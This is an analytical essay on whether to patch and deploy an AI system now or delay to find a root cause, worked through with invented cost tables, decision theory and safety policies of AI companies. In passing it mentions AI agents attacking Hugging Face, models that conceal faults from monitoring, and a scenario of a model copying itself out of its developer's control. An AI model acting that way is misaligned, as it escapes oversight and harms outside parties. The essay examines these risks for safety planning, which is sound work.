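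Anthropic's scores for biased reasoning partly show why it is useful to track a problem across versions. The company ran the same 12 scenarios on eleven models. Most of the older ones averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9. The score improved to 2.4 with Claude Mythos Preview, rose again to about 4 with Mythos 5, then fell to 1.7 with Opus 5 and 1.6 with Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic had stopped testing after Mythos Preview, it might have thought the problem was nearly solved.

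These scores track a behaviour rather than a particular fix, because Anthropic changed many parts of its training between versions. It also chose scenarios that had brought out biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and other production models, which may make those models look worse than later ones. To test whether one fix lasts, a developer would have to choose the tests before applying it, keep them out of training, and run them on each new version with and without the fix.

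## Weighing harm avoided now against risk carried forward

A developer often has to act before she has had time to find out whether a fix will last. Suppose she finds a failure in a chatbot that people already use, and the same failure affects the next version, which is due for release. Her patch stops the failure in tests. She can patch the chatbot now and release the next version on schedule, or delay both until she has found the cause. The patch will fix the whole problem if the cause is shallow, but if it is deep, the failure will return in a worse form after more people have come to rely on the system.

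| Invented example: total cost | Cause is shallow | Cause is deep |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and deploy | 1 | 40 |
| Delay | 3 | 8 |

Delay harms users in both cases, because they live with the failure for longer and go without the better version. The harm is greater if the failure has a deep cause, which takes longer to find and repair.

If p is the probability of a deep cause, the expected losses are

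patch and deploy = (1 − p) × 1 + p × 40 = 1 + 39p

delay = (1 − p) × 3 + p × 8 = 3 + 5p

Patching and delay lead to the same average harm when 34p = 2, where p is the chance of a deep cause, so delay is better once p exceeds about 6%. At 10%, the average harm is 4.9 with patching and 3.5 with delay.

This calculation applies the earlier two-period sum to a single decision, and it has the same weakness. If patching a deep cause leads to a loss of D instead of 40, the break-even chance is 2 / (D − 6), which is 50% when D is 10 and about 0.5% when D is 400. Two people who agree on how likely a deep cause is can therefore still disagree about whether to patch, because they estimate D differently.

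The effects of delay are easier to estimate, because companies have begun to experience them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the stricter security OpenAI introduced after its agents attacked Hugging Face caused significant costs and delays to its research. The company also estimated that its expanded monitoring added 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Nobody can put a comparable figure on the harm these measures prevented.

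The split between shallow and deep is also a simplification. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, argue that failures in complex systems rarely have a single root cause, and that it is more useful to ask how factors such as weak monitoring or pressure to release contributed. On that view, a developer who delays release until she has found a single root cause might wait a very long time. She would do better to decide in advance which contributing factors she needs to change first.

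### Risks on both sides

The developer has to know which risks belong in the table before she can fill it in. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener developed a method for this, called risk-risk analysis, in *Risk versus Risk* (1995). In their terms, the target risk is the danger a measure is meant to reduce, and a countervailing risk is any danger the measure creates or increases. They sort countervailing risks by whether they involve the same type of harm as the target risk and whether they affect the same people.

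| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Same type of harm | Risk offset: an anti-sycophancy dataset makes a model more sycophantic | Risk transfer: one town's levee raises the flood level in the next |
| Different type of harm | Risk substitution: a chatbot becomes less sycophantic but colder | Risk transformation: a patch for rude answers leads to an earlier release, which harms people who never used the chatbot |

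The examples in the table are not Graham and Wiener's own. Most of the long-run risks from patches belong in the bottom right cell. Risks in that cell are the easiest to overlook because the people harmed are not customers and are not complaining.

Graham and Wiener advise analysts to compare risks not only by size but also by how many people each one affects, how certain the estimates are, who bears the harm and when. These considerations make the comparison more complete, but the advice doesn't include a way to trade one against another.

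The legal scholars Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz (2002) objected that analysts using this approach look for the unintended harms of a safety rule but neglect its unintended benefits. Analysts weighing patches risk the same mistake. A repair method that also works on the next model, or an experiment from which researchers learn something about the fault, belongs in the table as much as any countervailing risk.

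Hendrycks and Mazeika designed something similar for AI research in 2022. Their "x-risk sheet" is a 15-item questionnaire that researchers fill in about their own safety papers. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential.) In question 10, researchers describe a way in which the work "hastens general capabilities or the onset of x-risks". Hendrycks and Mazeika also recommend measuring both how much a method improves safety and whether it makes models more capable in general. For example, training a model on users' preferences can make it more capable because users prefer smarter models. A method that improves both safety and capability may not reduce total risk.

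This would help with patches that speed up AI progress, but that is only part of the problem. Hendrycks and Mazeika only briefly mention the argument that safety work could create a false sense of security and lead companies to deploy sooner. They replied in 2022 that many companies clearly lacked credible safety efforts, though they thought researchers should watch for this effect later. After the pauses and releases of 2026, the argument deserves more space on the sheet.

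### When the loss comes later

Economists usually count a later loss as smaller than the same loss today. At a discount rate r, a loss t years away has a present value of

loss / (1 + r)ᵗ

In the deploy-or-delay example, suppose 39 of the 40 units arrive only after t years, while the losses from delay arrive now. The table shows how likely a deep cause must be for delay to be better.

| Invented example: years until the later loss | No discounting | 1% a year | 3% a year |
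|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.9% | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| 20 | 5.9% | 7.4% | 12% |
| 50 | 5.9% | 11% | 51% |

When a loss is far enough away, discounting alone can decide whether to patch. At an annual discount rate of 3%, patching is the better choice if the loss is more than about 58 years away, even if the cause is certainly deep.

Whether to discount later losses depends on the reason for discounting. One common reason is that people expect to be richer later, so losing a given sum of money will matter less to them, but that doesn't make a death in 2076 less bad than one today. The other is impatience. Frank Ramsey, whose 1928 work underlies much of the modern theory, called discounting later enjoyments for that reason "ethically indefensible". The later loss may also never happen, perhaps because someone finds a root-cause fix first. An analyst should account for that when estimating the loss's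 probability, and including it in the discount rate as well would count it twice.

People who expect dangerous AI systems soon may not need to resolve much of this dispute about the ethics of discounting. Over five years, a 3% discount rate raises the break-even chance only from 5.9% to 7.0%, a tiny change compared with the disagreement about how large the later loss would be.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) assumes that AI will bring a stream of benefits and a stream of costs from accidents, misuse and social disruption. The country or company that gets advanced AI first benefits sooner, but one that starts later and manages its risks better may eventually gain more in total. Jackson illustrates this with a notional chart in which the later starter's costs are 5% lower.

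In a hypothetical example, a leader gains 100 units a year from AI and loses 90, for a net gain of 10. A rival starts five years later and gains the same amount but loses 5% less, or 85.5, for a net gain of 14.5. The rival's total net gain overtakes the leader's about 16 years after the leader started. If the leader's losses were 102 a year instead, it would have a net loss of 2 units every year, while the rival would have a net gain of about 3.

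This is a good argument for delay, provided that the time goes into reducing later costs. But the result depends on costs being almost as large as benefits, as they are in the two scenarios Jackson charts. If the leader lost only 10 units a year, the same 5% advantage would take about 900 years to make up for the delay. Jackson also keeps costs constant over time, leaves out human extinction, and explicitly ignores the possibility that one generation gets most of the benefits while another bears most of the costs. The last of these omissions is the most important for judging a patch that prevents harm today and adds to risk later.

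### Learning before an irreversible step

If the developer could find out whether the cause was deep before she chose, she would patch when it was shallow and delay when it was deep. At a 10% chance of a deep cause, her expected loss would be

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7

Without that knowledge, her best choice is to delay, at 3.5. It is therefore worth giving up at most 1.8 units to learn the truth before choosing.

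Real tests are less informative. Suppose a test flags 80% of deep causes and wrongly flags 5% of shallow ones. She delays if it flags the failure and patches if it does not. Her best expected loss without the test was 3.5, and with it her expected loss is about 2.4. The reduction of about 1.1 units is still large for this decision, which is one reason to spend money on good tests.

The value of learning before acting depends on whether the decision-maker can undo her choice. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), about natural areas that people can develop but not restore. If she expects to learn more about what an area is worth, keeping it intact has an extra value, because she can still develop it later. Economists call this option value, and it exists even if she doesn't dislike risk.

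Suppose the developer in the example could withdraw the system as soon as a deep cause became apparent, reducing the loss from patching in that case from 40 to 10. With a 10% chance of a deep cause, the average loss from patching would then be 1.9, well below the 3.5 for delay, and learning first would reduce the average loss by only 0.2 units. Most of the original 1.8-unit reduction therefore came from the irreversible part of the loss.

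A company can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers, as OpenAI did within a day in April 2025, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's policy on severe risks, reflects this difference. It sets five criteria that a dangerous capability must meet to be tracked closely, and one is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". The capability must also be measurable, but a patch's effect on a later failure usually can't be measured.

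Developers can make some decisions easier to reverse. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report by IT之家 on OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines, the company wants to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model. Such a model might have written training data for its successors or scored their answers, and developers would need to know where it was used to remove its influence. Few other proposals deal directly with how a fault passes from one model to the next.

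Arrow and Fisher's argument is harder to apply when people learn by using a system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff access to a model trained for very long tasks. The staff saw failures that the company's evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Waiting longer before the trial would probably not have revealed those failures, so the small trial was more useful than a long delay.

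Delay can have irreversible effects too. Harm to a user from an unpatched chatbot can't always be undone, and a company that waits may lose its lead to a less careful one. Delay has option value only if somebody uses the time to investigate. If a company holds back a model for three months while its staff work on something else, it accepts the harms of delay without learning anything about the risk.

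### When nobody agrees on the probabilities

All of this depends on the probability of a deep cause, which people dispute more than anything else in the case of AI. If one adviser puts it at 2% and another at 20%, the developer should patch on the first estimate (1.8 against 3.1) and delay on the second (4.0 against 8.8). Averaging the two gives 11%, which favours delay, but the average is no better founded than the estimates themselves.

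Minimax regret avoids the dispute because it doesn't use probabilities. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| Invented example: regret | Cause is shallow | Cause is deep | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch and deploy | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| Delay | 2 | 0 | 2 |

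The rule strongly favors delay. But it would favor delay just as strongly if the chance of a deep cause were one in a million, when the average loss would be almost exactly 1 from patching and 3 from delay. A developer who always followed the rule would hold back many harmless releases. The rule is most useful when people have no idea how likely a deep cause is, and least useful when they agree that it is very unlikely.

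In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes proposed a method between these two that is now known as robust decision making. Analysts test each strategy under consideration against many plausible futures, usually with a computer model. They look for the conditions in which a strategy does badly, revise it and test it again. The aim is a strategy that does acceptably in most futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. People consider probabilities only at the end, when they ask whether the conditions that would make a strategy fail are likely enough to worry about.

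To decide whether to deploy or delay, the developer could vary both the chance of a deep cause and the harm that results from patching one. The table shows how much more harm patching does than delay, on average, in each possible future.

| Invented example: chance of a deep cause | Deep cause costs 10 | Costs 40 | Costs 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −2.0 | −1.7 | +1.9 |
| 10% | −1.6 | +1.4 | +37 |
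| 30% | −0.8 | +8.2 | +116 |

Patching never reduces the loss by more than 2 units, but it can increase it by more than 100, so delay looks like the robust choice. But if she left out the last column because she found it far-fetched, patching would be better in four of the six remaining futures. The argument is now about which futures count as plausible, rather than how likely each one is.

The developer also has to vary the estimated harm from delay, because an analysis that varies only the dangers of acting will nearly always recommend waiting. If waiting let a reckless competitor set the industry's standards, delay might cause 20 or 25 units of harm instead of 3 or 8, and patching would be better unless the chance of a deep cause exceeded 56%.

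Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies robust decision making to the safety policies of AI companies. If people base plans on a forecast, he argues, they tend either to reach deadlock because they can't agree on the assumptions or to become overconfident and fail when the forecast is wrong. He thinks current policies have a "robustness gap" because they concentrate on preventing failures and neglect what happens when prevention fails. (By robustness he means something closer to resilience.)

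Mengesha proposes a public registry of plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a company's control. AI companies, cloud providers and governments would then file "if-then" plans, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A company might have to post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act. People who disagree about the chance of a disaster can still compare plans for one, so the registry avoids much of the dispute over probabilities.

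The proposal is untested, and Mengesha gives good reasons why companies might resist it. A company that commits itself gives up money and flexibility for benefits that everyone shares. The registry is also limited to crisis responses, so it could show what a company would do if a patch failed, but not whether the patch had made failure more likely.

### Triggers set in advance

A developer can also start with one option and decide now what would make her switch to another. Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel and colleagues set out a method for this in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013), using Dutch water management as the example. Planners work out the conditions under which each measure would stop being good enough, and map the measures that could follow it. They then choose what to monitor and which readings will trigger the next step. A town might raise its dikes now and reserve land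 so that it can widen the river if the water rises beyond a certain level.

The trigger for starting a deeper repair has to leave enough time to finish it. In an invented example, a chatbot's failures double every month, the repair takes three months, and the most anyone would tolerate is 800 failures a month. Work on the repair must start by the time failures reach 100 a month, when the problem still looks small.

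In the deploy-or-delay example, suppose monitoring costs 0.3 units and, when it detects a deep cause in time, lets the developer withdraw the system at a cost of 10 instead of 40. With a 10% chance of a deep cause, patching with a trigger costs 2.8 on average if monitoring works 80% of the time, and 3.7 if it works only half the time. Delay costs 3.5, so patching with a trigger is better only if monitoring works more than about 57% of the time.

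That requirement is fairly easy to meet for ordinary faults, such as sycophancy, that show up in use. It is much harder to meet for a model that conceals its fault, because the warning may never come. A trigger is also useless if the first visible failure is a catastrophe.

AI companies already use preset triggers. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with High capability in a tracked area needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI also expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious security violation is false. Staff can apply this rule without agreeing on how dangerous the model is.

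Setting a trigger for restarting is harder. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September 2026. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that it resumed on 1 October with additional safeguards. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Testers will nearly always find something, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI restarted too soon. But the company had made only a general promise to wait until it was confident in its safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether it met its own condition.

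OpenAI has since proposed a series of triggers for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety techniques improve. OpenAI would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI publishes. A poor measure undermines the scheme because a company could pass the danger point without reaching the trigger.

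Triggers can also weaken safeguards. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy proposals would let a company lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed the same capability threshold without them. He sees this as a relaxation of commitments, and it does little to limit the damage if something goes wrong.

### Safety cases

Developers need to bring these estimates together, most likely in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early proposal for AI, took the idea from six British industries that already used it. It defines a safety case in terms of a system's deployment in a particular setting, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) likewise ties the argument to a given context.

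OpenAI extended the idea from deployment to training in its September 2026 guidelines. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that they can't yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in new ways at each level of capability. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. It acknowledged that the new requirements slowed releases.

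Some of the guidelines that thezvi lists in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* bear directly on a patch's later effects. They cover pre-mortems (in which people imagine that a training run has gone wrong and explain why), a complete account of the remaining risks, the ability to roll back, and a search for the root cause after an incident. Thezvi thinks the list is good but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and worries about the habit of enumerating risks. That worry seems justified, since a developer can list every risk she has thought of and still miss the most important one.

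The guidelines also offer a simple way to handle disputed probabilities. IT之家 reports that several senior managers would review each case and that any of them could veto the run. Suppose three managers put the chance of a deep cause at 2%, 4% and 10%. Their average is 5.3%, just low enough to patch and deploy, but the third manager would veto the release. A veto gives the decision to whoever is most worried, which makes sense when a mistake in one direction is much worse than in the other. It will also block some good releases, and will block more as reviewers are added.

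Even so, a safety case of this kind doesn't quantify how a patch affects later risk, and neither do the other tools proposed for AI.

| Tool | What people judge with it | Treatment of a patch's later effects |
|---|---|---|
| Jackson's analysis | Total benefits and costs for a country or company | None, and yearly costs stay constant |
| Mengesha's registry | Plans for responding to a crisis | Could include a plan for a failed patch |
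| Hendrycks and Mazeika's sheet | A piece of safety research | Asks for them in words, without a score |
| OpenAI's guidelines | One training run | Remaining risks, rollback and tracing, without a score |

In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) grade companies' frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, one of which is whether the framework accounts for uncertainty. But they grade a company's whole policy, not a particular fix, and they weight every criterion equally while accepting that some probably matter more.

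The gap results partly from how people define safety cases. The definitions concern a particular system in a particular setting, while a patch's most worrying effects may appear in a later model or another company's release schedule. A developer could add a page on these effects to her safety case. It would be good to start with Question 10 of the x-risk sheet, then state how large the effect would have to be to reverse her decision. An estimate of the effect's actual size would usually be a guess, and a grade from A to F might make it look more reliable than a guess.

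### The people harmed now

These methods could also be an excuse for doing nothing. In 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in AI development, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on an earlier paper about language models objected that it focused on hypothetical future risks and ignored the harm companies were already doing with AI. The same objection applies to anyone who would withhold a patch to reduce long-run risk. Some of the people the patch would protect are already being hurt, while the later victims are only predicted.

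The arithmetic makes this objection stronger. If someone claims that a deep cause would eventually do a million units of harm instead of 40, delay is better whenever the chance of a deep cause exceeds 0.0002%. No test could show that the chance is below that, so whoever names the largest disaster wins every argument. The problem is worse with extinction. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest dividing risk by people's ability to cope, which makes the risk infinite when they can't cope at all. If every option carries some chance of an infinite loss, we can't rank them by expected loss.

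The usual reply is that future victims will be as real as present ones, and that ignoring them because they can't complain is also neglect. The reply is right that later harm should count, but it gives no reason to believe any particular estimate of that harm. Someone who wants to withhold a patch should have to explain how the patch would lead to later harm and give some evidence for it. If the harm is extinction, they should compare its probability under each option, including delay, instead of multiplying an enormous loss by a tiny probability.

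It also matters who bears the harm and the risk. Delaying a patch saves a company's engineers some trouble but harms its users in the meantime, and deploying too early brings the company revenue while outsiders bear much of the risk. thezvi suggests that some damage from AI training might be acceptable if it were limited and the company could and did pay for it, but that unlimited damage is very different. This test is reasonable for property damage and financial losses, but less so for deaths.

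Developers can often avoid the conflict because they have options besides deploying and delaying. The developer in the example could patch the current chatbot and hold back only the next version while she looks for the cause. Suppose the loss from this is 2 units if the cause is shallow and 9 if it is deep, where the 9 is slightly more than for full delay because the patch hides some clues. At a 10% chance of a deep cause, the average loss is 2.7, compared with 3.5 for delay and 4.9 for patching and deploying. This option is the best of the three whenever the chance is between about 3% and 50%, and its largest regret is 1.

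If a patch can be released separately from a new model that raises long-run concerns, present users are protected at once and the concerns affect only the new model. The decision is harder when the two can't be separated, for example when the patch exists only as part of the new model, as OpenAI's deeper fix for sycophancy did in GPT-5.
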